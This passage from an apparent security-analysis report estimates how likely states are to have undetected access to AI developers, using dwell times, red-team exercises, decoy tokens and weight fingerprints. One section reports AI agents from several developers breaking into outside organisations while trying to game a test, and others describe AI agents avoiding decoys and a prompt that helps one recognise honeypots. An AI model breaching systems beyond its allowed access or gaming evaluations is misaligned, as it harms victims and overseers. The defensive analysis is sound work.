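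5. The median is the time by which half of the detections have happened, so e^(−(h + c)t) = 1/2.

The two results are:

median dwell time among detected cases = ln 2 / (h + c)

share ever detected = h / (h + c)

The espionage median of 122 days implies that h + c, the combined rate of detection and departure, is about 0.57 per cent a day. It does not show how much of that rate comes from each.

| Share ever detected | h, per day | c, per day | Median among detected cases | Intrusions for every 10 detected |
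|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.06% | 122 days | 11 |
| 50% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 122 days | 20 |
| 10% | 0.06% | 0.51% | 122 days | 100 |

A 122-day median is equally probable in all three rows, so observing it doesn't help us tell them apart. More cases would make the estimate of h + c more precise, but we still couldn't work out the detection share from dwell times alone.

Poor detection does not lengthen the recorded dwell times, because the intruders who would have taken longest to find leave before anyone finds them. If every intruder left within a month, no recorded dwell time could exceed a month, however poor the defences were.

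A falling median dwell time is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose victims detect half of all intrusions and the median then drops from 122 days to 61. If intruders leave at the same rate as before, the share detected has risen to 75 per cent. If the rate of detection is unchanged and intruders are leaving sooner, the share detected has fallen to 25 per cent.

An analyst could separate h from c by finding out how long spies stay when nobody disturbs them, for instance from an attacker's own files. If the average undisturbed stay were two years, a median dwell time of 122 days would imply that victims detect 76 per cent of intrusions. If the average undisturbed stay were 200 days, the same median would imply that they detect only 12 per cent.

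### What the constant-rate model leaves out

In the model, an intruder who leaves unseen is never found, but real victims sometimes discover a theft afterwards. Criminals began stealing documents from companies' Oracle business software in 2025, probably in August, and the victims received extortion emails in September. Spies do not usually send such emails, but an intelligence agency may find the stolen files on a server the spies use.

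If victims later discover a fraction r of the intruders who left unseen, the share ever detected becomes:

(h + rc) / (h + c)

With r at one third, a detection share of 10 per cent rises to 40 per cent, and a share of 90 per cent rises to 93 per cent. These late discoveries also lengthen the recorded dwell times, because dwell time is counted until detection even if the intruder has already left. Mandiant breaks down its medians by who first reported the intrusion, but not by whether the intruder was still inside.

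The model also assumes that all intruders are alike and that their chance of being caught never changes. Mandiant's overall figures don't fit these assumptions. If every intruder faced the same constant detection rate, a median of 14 days would mean that only about one case in 7,000 lasted more than six months, but about one in nine did. The median would also be the same whether victims or outsiders found the intruder, but it was 9 days when victims did and 26 when outsiders did.

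The overall figures therefore mix easy-to-find and hard-to-find intrusions. An intruder may also be most visible in the first days, while exploring the network and installing tools, and much harder to notice after obtaining valid passwords. Espionage cases may be more uniform, but they presumably still range from careless operations to very skilled ones. Responders seldom see the skilled ones, so the 122-day median mostly describes the kind of spy that companies catch.

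### Biases in the recorded cases

Statisticians call a sample truncated when it can include a case only if some event, here detection, happened in time. An intruder who broke in during October 2025 and stays hidden for 13 months cannot appear in the figures for 2025.

If the number of intrusions is steady, long cases from earlier years make up for the missing ones. If it is growing, recent intrusions outnumber old ones, and only their short cases have had time to end. With growth at rate g, the median becomes:

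ln 2 / (h + c + g)

If the number of espionage intrusions were growing by 50 per cent a year, a recorded median dwell time of 122 days would imply a true median of about 152 days for intrusions that are eventually detected. The recorded median could understate the true one by more for AI developers if states have only recently made them a priority, because an intrusion that began last year cannot yet have a recorded dwell time of three years.

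Missing logs can also make the recorded times too short. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days to save money. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves the victim of a BRICKSTORM intrusion with no record of how the intruder got in. Monitoring software on individual computers usually keeps detailed data for only 7 to 30 days. If an intruder entered 400 days ago and the oldest surviving trace is 90 days old, the recorded dwell time is 90 days.

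The median of 122 days for espionage shows that investigators often do find older evidence. Some intruders try to prevent this. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that deleted login records, changed the dates on files and ran its programs only in memory. Keeping logs for only a short time also makes it harder to discover intruders who have already left, which lowers the share ever detected.

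Finally, responders see only the companies that hire them. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may not need outside help, and missing such cases skews the recorded dwell times upward. Small companies may not be able to afford a responder, and many may never notice the intrusion.

Leading AI developers have more money and presumably more skilled security staff than most of Mandiant's clients, which should shorten their dwell times, but they may also attract more skilled intruders. Mandiant's sample includes similar organisations, since technology companies were the largest group in its 2025 cases, at 17 per cent. But Mandiant does not publish a separate espionage median for them.

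### From dwell time to prevalence

Dwell times are more useful for estimating prevalence, which is incidence multiplied by mean duration. In the constant-rate model, the mean stay of all intruders, detected or not, is 1 / (h + c). A median of 122 days gives a mean of 122 ÷ 0.693, or 176 days, whatever share of intruders is detected.

Suppose states successfully enter the leading AI developers twice a year in total. On average, 2 × 176 ÷ 365 = 0.96 intrusions are under way at any time. If intrusions begin independently and at a steady rate, the number under way follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.96), or about 62 per cent.

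| Successful intrusions per year | Chance that one is under way, mean stay 176 days | Chance that one is under way, mean stay 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 9% | 19% |
| One every two years | 21% | 42% |
| One | 38% | 66% |
| Two | 62% | 88% |
| Five | 91% | more than 99% |

The calculation requires the mean duration. Using Mandiant's overall median of 14 days instead would give a probability of only 7 per cent for two intrusions a year. Even for Mandiant's full set of cases, the mean is much longer than the median, because about 6 per cent of cases lasted more than a year. Assigning a plausible typical length to each band in Mandiant's distribution gives a mean of roughly three months.

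A minority of very well-hidden intruders could raise the mean further without changing the published figures. If four in five intrusions lasted an average of 176 days and the rest lasted five years undetected, the mean stay would be 506 days. With two intrusions a year, the chance that at least one is under way at any given time would rise from 62 to 94 per cent. The median among detected cases would still be 122 days.

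Intrusions that come in bursts would lower the chance, because the same average number of intrusions would leave more days with nobody inside. For example, a state might enter several developers through the same software flaw and then do nothing for a year.

The incidence is the hardest number to obtain because it must include undetected intrusions. If developers detect one state intrusion a year and that is 90 per cent of the total, the true incidence is 1.1 a year, and the chance that one is under way is 41 per cent. If it is 10 per cent of the total, the incidence is 10 a year and the chance is 99 per cent. Dwell times cannot show which detection rate is correct, so the estimate needs evidence about detection from another source.

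This calculation bears most directly on the claim that spies currently have access, out of the four claims. It shows that even a low rate of successful intrusions gives a substantial chance that one is under way, because spies stay for months. It adds almost nothing to the claim that spies have had any access, which depends on the number of intrusions and not on how long they last.

The 62 per cent is also the long-run share of days on which at least one intruder would be inside, so a state would have regular opportunities for the systematic collection of insights, though an intruder with access to the wrong machines might learn little. Dwell times are no basis for estimating how often anyone steals current weights, but short ones would be little reassurance, because copying out a terabyte can take less than a day and Mandiant warned in 2022 that a determined attacker needs only a few days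 to reach his objective.

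## Detection rates from red-team exercises and from intrusions with known attackers

A more direct way to measure the detection probability is to stage an intrusion. In a red-team exercise, friendly specialists attack an organisation's network as a real adversary would. They log when they got in, what they reached and how long they stayed. An assessor can then compare the log with what the defenders noticed, a comparison that only a foreign intelligence service could make for a real spy.

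Exercises yield two rates:

success rate = intrusions ÷ attempts

detection rate = detected intrusions ÷ intrusions

Suppose red teams attack 20 companies and get into 16, and the companies discover four of the 16 intrusions. The success rate is 80 per cent and the detection rate is 25 per cent, so there are four intrusions for every one detected.

Red-team exercises do not measure how often states attempt intrusions. At these rates, ten attempts a year would produce eight intrusions and two detections, while one attempt every five years would produce an intrusion about every six years. An analyst estimating how often real intrusions occur therefore needs a separate estimate of the number of attempts.

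### Five months inside a federal agency

In the most detailed published exercise, in 2023, CISA sent a team to imitate a state attacker at a large US civilian agency without warning the agency's security centre. The team got into one part of the network through a server the agency had not updated, and into another by sending staff phishing emails. It eventually took control of the agency's main network, reached its most sensitive systems and crossed into the networks of partner organisations.

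After five months, the team told the security centre what it had been doing. The centre did not appear to be investigating and had never asked CISA whether any suspicious event was part of an exercise. Once the team had met its first objectives, it had tried to attract attention by using a wider and often cruder range of methods, and it had left the system logs intact throughout.

Whether the agency detected anything depends on what counts as detection. Its security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the one in the first deceptive email, but staff did not always review the alerts. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network without the security centre knowing. The team saw them doing it and moved its tools elsewhere. An assessor would record a detection if alarms counted, and might record one if employees' suspicions counted,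 but would record none if the agency had to realise that it had an intruder. Only the last definition matches the detection probability in the basic equation, and a published rate is of little use without the definition behind it.

A fault in one of the red team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of data over the network in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take 125 afternoons to move, and a developer presumably watches its weights more closely than this agency watched an ordinary workstation. But the size of the weights helps protect them only if the developer monitors for large transfers.

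The team also changed the dates on files, which misled the agency's investigators about when the breach had begun. Responders rely on the same kind of evidence to measure dwell times.

### Other government and financial exercises

CISA has reported on other exercises at organisations that run critical infrastructure. In one, at a large organisation with mature security, its team gained lasting access, moved between several distant sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones (CISA, 2023). That exercise lasted three months in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure*. In another, the team took over a server that controls access to the whole network, and a screen from which staff monitor industrial equipment (CISA, 2024). That organisation had a gap that BRICKSTORM's operators also exploit: it relied heavily on monitoring individual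 computers and had too little protection on the network itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Red Team Exercise Offers Ways to Tighten Infrastructure Cybersecurity*.

The Pentagon runs far more of these tests. Its independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), supported 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program*. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 covers nine military commands and four services. Most had effective outer defences, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded. Several commands had become quicker to detect and respond, and stopped more attacks before the red team reached its objective.

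Those findings suggest that the success rate depends heavily on where the attacker starts. Someone who begins inside the network, as a recruited employee does, skips the part of the defence that worked best. The US government has probably run enough exercises to calculate a useful detection rate for military networks, but outsiders cannot calculate one because DOT&E gives no percentages and the report on each command is classified.

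British regulators test important banks, insurers and market operators through a programme called CBEST, in which testers attack live systems using scenarios based on intelligence about real threats. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests. The testers succeeded with 469 separate tactics, an average of 36 per test, and exploited poorly tuned alarms and weak detection of data leaving the network.

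The figure of 469 is not a success rate, because a single intrusion involves many tactics and there is no matching count of the tactics that failed or that the defenders noticed. The same firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and on average they exceeded their targets in every category. They gave themselves the highest marks for day-to-day operations, which include detecting and analysing threats. These ratings are a reason to discount an organisation's own opinion of how well it would detect a spy, although they cover a slightly different ability from the one the testers challenged.

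None of these publications gives a detection rate that an analyst could use in the basic equation, but they make it very plausible that a competent attacker can enter a large, well-funded organisation and stay for months. In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E went further and said that years of its work supported the assumption that adversaries had breached the Pentagon's networks. Red-team successes alone cannot establish that a breach occurred, because they do not show whether an adversary tried.

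### What a handful of exercises can show

Suppose defenders fail to detect any of ten exercises. The true detection rate need not be zero, because a run of bad luck could produce the same result. If d is the detection rate and the exercises are independent, the chance of no detections in n exercises is:

(1 − d)^n

The usual practice is to keep every value of d that gives the observed result at least a 5 per cent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for d gives the highest such value:

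d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Exercises, none detected | Highest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 45 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if defenders had missed all three CISA exercises entirely, similar organisations might still catch more than half of such intruders. If defenders detected five exercises out of ten, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate would still run from 19 to 81 per cent.

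A result of none in ten would still set a useful minimum for the dark figure. If a group of similar companies had discovered three real intrusions, a detection rate of at most 26 per cent would imply a true total of about 12 or more. The result would set no maximum, because the detection rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Exercises can also separate the two quantities that dwell times mix together, the daily chances of detection (h) and of leaving undetected (c). A red team stays until the exercise ends, so its record depends on h alone. If no exercise ends in detection, the highest plausible value is roughly:

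h = 3 ÷ total days inside

One undetected exercise of 150 days allows h to be as high as 2 per cent a day. This limit is too high to be useful, because Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage already implies that h and c sum to only 0.57 per cent. Ten undetected exercises of that length would lower the limit to 0.2 per cent. If spies were as hard to find as red teams, victims would then detect at most 0.2 ÷ 0.57, or 35 per cent, of spies before they left. That could rule out the most optimistic row of the earlier table, in which victims detect 90 per cent.

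### Which way the exercises err

Red teams work under rules that spies ignore, and the rules push the two rates in different directions.

| Feature of the exercise | Measured success rate | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Some systems are off-limits | Too low | Could be either |
| It lasts a week or two | Too low | Could be either |
| Defenders know it is coming | Too low | Too high |
| The team is less skilled than a state | Too low | Too high |
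| The team leaves logs intact | Little effect | Too high |
| Only instructive failures get published | Too high | Too low |

Red-team exercises often exclude some systems. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists off-limits networks and subsystems among the weaknesses of that year's cyber tests. In 2023 the Pentagon could not independently test the commercial clouds that held some of its classified data, because it had too little access to the providers' infrastructure. An AI developer that rents computing power could face the same obstacle. If the excluded systems are the least closely watched, the exercise will overstate the detection rate.

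A short exercise gives defenders less time to detect the team, but it also forces the team to hurry, which makes it more conspicuous. If the daily chance of detection is 0.28 per cent, the value at which victims in the constant-rate model catch half of all spies, the same defences would detect the team in only 4 per cent of two-week exercises and about a third of five-month exercises. DOT&E runs some longer operations because more time lets a team explore quietly and find weaknesses that a short exercise would miss. It also says that a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any outer defence eventually, so a short exercise will understate attackers' success rate.

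Defenders may know something about even an unannounced exercise. Before the 2022 test, CISA agreed some details with certain staff at the organisation. At the federal agency, it promptly told a few trusted contacts about the server that needed updating, but the agency still took more than two weeks to fix it and never properly investigated it.

Familiarity with a red team's methods can raise detection rates, just as advance warning can. The agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal red teams, which worked in characteristic ways. CISA's team worked differently and avoided nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. A company that reports catching its own red team every time may only have learned to recognise that team's methods.

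The difference in skill between red teams and state attackers probably matters most for AI developers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and state attackers, and by 2023 the teams had lost many of their most experienced members. A few months' work by such a team is also far below OC5, RAND's highest category of attacker capability. A detection rate measured in exercises is therefore best treated as an upper bound on the rate for the most capable states.

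Selection bias makes that ceiling less reliable. CISA writes its advisories to teach defenders, and an exercise caught on the first day would teach them less, so the published cases may show worse detection than average. A programme that reported every exercise would avoid this bias, which is why the classified Pentagon results would be more informative than CISA's even if they covered weaker red teams.

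### Intrusions by AI companies' own agents

In 2026 AI companies unintentionally created something close to a red-team exercise without rules when several of their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into outside organisations. The intrusions were real and the victims had no warning, but the companies had records of what the agents had done.

| Victim | When the agents got in | When the developer knew | When the victim or the public knew |
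|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The government heard on 10 September |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July |

Google's Gemini also entered three organisations, which makes at least eight victims in all.

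Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the attack before OpenAI did. It made the attack public within five days of its start, and OpenAI did not conclude until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. But these attackers were far more conspicuous than a spy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents were trying to work out how a test would score them and had little reason to hide for months.

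In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI learned of the access six to eleven weeks after it happened, and the government heard between ten days and six weeks after that. Unless the government had already noticed something itself, it was unaware of the intrusion for 84 days. OpenAI already knew during the last part of that period, so the government's failure to detect the intrusion explains only part of the delay.

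A detection rate calculated from these cases would have to exclude any that became known only because the victim noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face may be one of these, since OpenAI identified its agents after Hugging Face's announcement. Including such cases would bias the sample towards detected intrusions, as happens in Mandiant's. The most useful cases are those that a developer found by searching its own records, though someone would have to ask each victim whether it had noticed anything before the developer contacted it.

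Even with perfect answers from all eight victims, the sample would be too small and unusual to estimate how often organisations miss a real intruder. If only Hugging Face had noticed, the detection rate could still plausibly be as high as 47 per cent. The true uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes independent cases and these came from only three developers, some from the same kind of faulty test. The victims also do not resemble a leading AI developer.

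The Medicare intrusion is weak evidence about how well OpenAI guards its secrets. The company's own computers connected to a government site, and the company did not recognise what had happened for at least six weeks. A spy copying files out of the company would also have to make outgoing connections. The evidence is weak because a developer may watch its test environments less closely than the systems that hold its weights. It still slightly lowers the detection probability that an outsider should assume for theft of research notes, which staff keep on many ordinary machines.

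### What an AI developer could publish

None of the exercises described above tested an AI developer. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust its defences could publish the number of exercises, how many teams got in, how many of those it detected, and how long each detection took. It would also have to say whether its staff had any warning and which systems were off-limits, but none of this would reveal a particular weakness.

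Suppose an organisation reported that unannounced outside teams had broken in ten times, for several months each time, and that it had discovered nine of the intrusions. Its lowest plausible detection rate against attackers of that skill would be 61 per cent. Together with a clean internal record, this would be real evidence against the claim that a state of ordinary ability currently has access. It would be much weaker evidence against the claim that a state is collecting insights, because red teams seldom test what employees reveal in casual conversation.

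Measuring how often theft of current weights is detected needs a separate exercise. The developer could place a dummy file of the same size beside the real weights and ask a red team to copy it out of the company. Repeating the test with different teams and at different speeds would show how slowly a thief would have to copy the weights to avoid detection, and whether the weights would still be current by the time the copying finished.

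## Decoys and canary tokens as a measure of unseen access

A dummy weights file left in place after a red-team exercise could also catch a real thief, because nobody at the company would have a reason to open it. Such a file is a honeytoken, or canary token, meaning a planted file, credential or record with no legitimate use. A honeypot is an entire fake computer or service with the same purpose. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security specialist Lance Spitzner with formalising the idea of honeytokens, and proposes tailoring them to each organisation. Spitzner listed four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

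A planted key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, works like this:

1. The defender creates a key that opens nothing of value and sets up an alert for any attempt to use it.
2. He leaves the key where an intruder would look, such as a configuration file on an engineer's laptop, and notes the location.
3. An intruder copies the key and tries it to find out what it opens.
4. Amazon logs the attempt and the defender receives an alert. Since he put that key in only one place, he also knows where the intruder has been.

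A decoy key triggers an alert even if the intruder tries it from another country months after taking it. It can also reveal a break-in at another company. Atlassian, a software company, describes leaving decoy keys with tempting names at a supplier, so that an alert shows that someone has breached the supplier.

Decoys have helped to detect and trace real intruders. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how an attacker inside the software company's systems set off an alert by testing a planted AWS key. The alert was the company's main sign of the intrusion, which staff contained within minutes. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, planted fake files about missile defence to hold the attention of an intruder he had already noticed. The intruder, who belonged to a group that sold material to the KGB, stayed connected long enough for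 the authorities to trace him to Hanover.

### How strong is an alarm?

Suppose an intruder who is present all year has a 38 per cent chance of setting off a decoy, and a company with no intruder has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm that year. An alarm is then 38 times as likely if there is an intruder as if there is not, and by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of an intruder from 10 per cent to 81 per cent. If the yearly chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent, the probability rises to only 30 per cent.

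False alarms are common on the public internet. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted canary keys on GitHub, alerts began within minutes, but almost all the attempts to use the keys came from a single company. False alarms should be much rarer inside a private network, although AI agents may change this. In one experiment in Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found a planted one, used it instead and set off the alarm. AI developers presumably run many agents on their own systems, so they would have to rule this out before concluding that they had an intruder. Even a genuine alarm does not show whether the intruder works for a state.

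A decoy is useful as an alarm even if most intruders never touch it, provided it rarely goes off by mistake. Using decoys to estimate undetected access is more demanding, because the defender can't infer anything from untouched decoys without knowing how likely an intruder would have been to touch one.

### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose a company plants 20 tokens, and an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of tripping each one during a year, independently of the others. The chance that he avoids all of them is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one token fires.

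Now suppose that 40 per cent of capable intruders recognise and avoid every decoy. Only the other 60 per cent can set one off, and the chance of an alarm falls to 0.6 × 64, or 38 per cent. In general, with n tokens, a chance p of tripping each one and a share b of intruders who avoid them all:

chance of at least one alarm = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If an observer starts the year thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of an intruder, and no alarm goes off that year, the probability falls to 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 1), which is also about 38 per cent. The table shows the results for more or fewer tokens.

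| Tokens | Chance of an alarm, no intruder avoids all decoys | Chance of an alarm, 40% avoid all decoys | 50% prior after a quiet year, none avoid | 50% prior after a quiet year, 40% avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 44% | 46% |
| 20 | 64% | 38% | 26% | 38% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 60% | Less than 0.1% | 29% |

Adding tokens beyond about 100 barely reduces the uncertainty, because what remains comes from intruders who would avoid any number of them. If 20 tokens stay silent for a year, the chance that an intruder, if there is one, is the kind who avoids decoys rises from 40 to 65 per cent. With 100 silent tokens, it rises to 99 per cent.

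Intruders may avoid decoys because they know what popular canary products look like, or because they have valid passwords and no need to try others. A recruited employee on the security team could also give them the list of decoys. Adding a second kind of decoy helps only if some of the intruders who avoid the first kind would fall for it. If 40 per cent of intruders avoid each kind, independently, only 16 per cent avoid both, and the probability that an intruder is present after a year without alerts could fall as low as 14 per cent, although an intruder with the list would still avoid both kinds.

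The calculation also assumes that the intruder was there all year and that the alarms worked. An intruder who arrived last month has had little time to make a mistake. Alarms can fail too. *Email Babel* (2017) leaked the passwords of decoy webmail accounts to see what criminals would do with them. Many criminals changed the passwords, which ended data collection from those accounts.

### Decoys against professional testers

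The figures of 5 and 40 per cent are invented, but experiments give some idea of how realistic they are. In the Tularosa study, 139 professional red-teamers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of them. About half the red-teamers also faced 50 decoys, which answered network scans much as real machines did, but every attempt to break into them failed. Half of those who faced decoys had read a warning that the network might contain deception.

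All 60 testers who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine, so the lowest plausible detection rate for such attackers is about 95 per cent. Those who had read the warning set off their first alert sooner, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21 for the others, apparently because some went looking for the deception. Only one tester correctly identified any decoy, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys.

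However, a single stray packet sent to a decoy counted as an alert, and anyone who scans a whole network will send one. A spy with valid passwords and plenty of time may never run such a scan. Attempts to log in to a decoy more closely resemble the use of a planted credential. Of the 30 testers who were not warned, 22 tried to log in to at least one decoy, compared with 11 of the 30 who were. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues took this as a sign that the warned testers had made less progress, and saw no evidence that the warning had led them to avoid decoys. The figure for warned testers is more relevant here, because a state would presumably expect a leading AI developer to use decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues note that the testers faced no real consequences, and that more than half of them normally spend a week or longer on such a job.

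Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, observe that attackers who learn of planted keys get nervous and may leave even genuine ones alone. That is good for security, but it makes an absence of alarms harder to interpret, because an intruder who has stopped trying keys sets off none.

### Honeywords and the shared blind spot

Research on passwords gives the clearest evidence that adding decoys does not help when they all miss the same intruders. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed that websites store false passwords, called honeywords, next to the real one for each account. A thief who steals and decodes the password file cannot tell which password is real, and a separate server raises an alarm if the thief logs in with a false one. With 19 honeywords per account, a thief who guesses blindly picks the real password 5 per cent of the time.

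Many people use the same or similar passwords on several sites, and criminals trade lists of them. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) tested an attack in which a thief knows the same person's passwords from other sites and picks the candidate most like them. Against the best method of generating honeywords, the thief chose the real password 54 per cent of the time. With 99 honeywords, the thief succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for blind guessing.

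The extra decoys also made false alarms more likely. Huang and colleagues measured how often someone who knew only the real password could provoke a false alarm within 1,000 guesses. The chance was above 27 per cent for every method with 19 honeywords, and above 34 per cent with 99. The thief's outside knowledge helped him with all the decoys at once, as a list of canary tokens would help a spy.

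### Leaked keys on public sites

Field studies show the chance of someone touching a decoy depends heavily on where it is. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* describes how researchers left canary credentials in many public places. Someone used one left on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in under a minute. In Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026), a vendor put 75 working keys in private code repositories and made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Discovery took about six minutes.

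Other decoys attract nobody. For APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), researchers created more than 100 publicly accessible storage folders on AWS and leaked the addresses of some of them. Uninvited visitors found folders by guessing their names rather than by following the leaked addresses, so if the researchers had relied on the leaks alone, they might have concluded that nobody was looking.

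None of these studies can supply the 5 per cent figure for a spy inside a company, because they mostly recorded automated searches of the open internet. Counts from public honeypots have the same limitation. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months, of which eight may have come from AI agents. Those figures cover attacks on the study's own servers, so they can't show how many intruders had entered any particular organisation.

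### Decoys against AI agents

Intruders increasingly use AI agents, which may respond to decoys differently than people do. Ghifiardi had a small AI model try to steal records from a mock service that had decoys and a real leaked key. In the two sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them all, found the real key and took the records in six steps.

Ghifiardi then tested another small model in 60 sessions, telling it where to look. It stole the records in all 20 sessions with the real key exposed and in none of the 20 with the leak removed. When he replaced the leaked key with a canary, the model again failed to steal the records, and it exposed its intrusion by using the canary in 19 of 20 sessions. A token's chance of firing can therefore range from close to zero to 95 per cent, depending on whether it lies on the attacker's route. However, the models were far weaker than current frontier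 systems, and there was only one target.

Instructions can also change how well an agent recognises decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI hacking tool called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, against 19 per cent without them. If an attacker adds such a prompt to every copy of an agent, all the copies become better at recognising the same decoys at once. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

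### Marks that reveal a theft afterwards

Some marks are useful only once stolen material reappears. A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a developer puts in a document or dataset and nowhere else. If another company's model can complete the string from its first few characters, the model's training data almost certainly included that text. The match would not show how the text got out, since an employee might have posted it publicly by mistake. A rival who reads about a technique and writes his own code for it would not copy the string, so these marks will miss most thefts of algorithmic insights.

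Model weights can carry marks too. A fingerprint is a pattern that training leaves in a model and that an independently trained model would not share. If a thief published stolen weights, the developer could compare them directly with its own. If the thief only offered the model through a website, the developer could compare its answers with those of the original. The developer can also add a mark deliberately, called a hidden trigger, by training the model to give a particular odd reply to a secret phrase. It can later send that phrase to any service it suspects of running a stolen copy.

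Suppose an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the expected reply to each of five secret phrases. If the chances are independent, the probability that it gives all five is one in 10^15. Coincidence would then be much less of a concern than whether the developer chose the phrases after seeing the suspect model's answers. The developer could remove that doubt by giving a third party an encrypted list of the phrases before seeing those answers.

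Triggers could also help distinguish theft from distillation. A model trained on another model's public answers may pick up many of its habits, so similar answers are weak evidence of stolen weights. Such a model is much less likely to learn the reply to a trigger phrase that nobody outside the developer has sent. A matching reply would still not identify the thief, who might have copied the weights from a business partner with legitimate access. Using different triggers for each stored copy would narrow the search. The absence of the reply would prove little, because a thief can retrain the model or filter its answers.

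All of this depends on someone being able to query or inspect the stolen model. A state that runs it on its own computers for its own officials or researchers gives the developer no chance to test it. The state also has good reason to keep the model private, since offering it publicly could expose the theft. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state would put a stolen model online, and an 80 per cent chance that the developer would then recognise it. If no stolen copy appears, an estimated 10 per cent chance of theft should fall only to 9.6 per cent.

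### What a developer would have to publish

No leading AI developer appears to publish results from its decoys. A bare statement that none had fired would be almost worthless, because it would be equally true of a company whose only decoy sat on a forgotten server. For outsiders to learn anything, a developer would have to publish:

- how many decoys of each kind were working, for how long, and how often staff tested the alerts;
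- what sort of systems they protected, such as office laptops, research code or the machines that can reach the weights;
- every alarm, including false ones, and what investigators found;
- how many unannounced outside teams had attacked while the decoys were in place, and how many reached their target without touching one.

The results of the outside attacks matter most because they measure the chance of an alarm directly, including the effect of any blind spot the teams share. If eight of ten teams set off a decoy, the estimated chance is 80 per cent, and a year without an alarm would lower a 50 per cent suspicion of an intruder to 17 per cent. With only ten tests, the margin of error on that chance runs from 44 to 97 per cent, so the remaining suspicion could reasonably be anywhere from about 3 to 36 per cent. The upper part of that range is safer to use if the suspected intruder is a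 state more skilled than the testers.

The developer should also commit in advance to publishing these figures every year. Otherwise it could report only the quiet years, although an unexplained gap would itself be a warning. The figures would tell an intruder that decoys exist, but not where they are. The decoys could still be useful, since the Tularosa testers who had read a vague warning set off alerts throughout the exercise.

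Such a record would be most useful for judging whether a state currently has access to the systems that contain the decoys. It would be of little use for detecting the collection of insights, which people can pass on in conversation, where no decoy can be placed. For theft of current weights, its usefulness would depend on whether a thief could reach the real file without triggering a decoy. An intruder who takes over the program that normally loads the weights would not need to open the dummy file beside them.

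## Zero-day rediscovery and the size of hidden stockpiles

An intruder can get past many alarms by entering through a software flaw that the defenders don't know about. A zero-day vulnerability, or zero-day, is a flaw with no publicly released fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. States keep their exploits secret, so outsiders have to infer the size of a stockpile, much as they do the number of penetrations.

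Estimates of hidden stockpiles usually start from the rediscovery rate, or collision rate, which is the share of flaws found by one party that someone else independently finds within a given period. The higher the rate, the more of a state's hidden flaws others should find, so a stockpile can stay hidden for years only if the rate is low. Two studies published in 2017 measured the rate and got quite different results.

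### RAND's private collection

For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart used the records of a private research group they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, more than half of them still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

They estimated how long exploits last with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An exploit "died" when someone outside the group made its flaw public, with or without a fix. Among the 127 exploits with usable dates, the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter died within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Because many were still alive when the data ended, the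 average depends on assuming the yearly chance of death stays constant.

To estimate the rediscovery rate, Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into intervals and calculated the share of the stockpile that outsiders found in each. The median was 5.76 per cent for one-year intervals and 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found about 40 per cent of the exploits.

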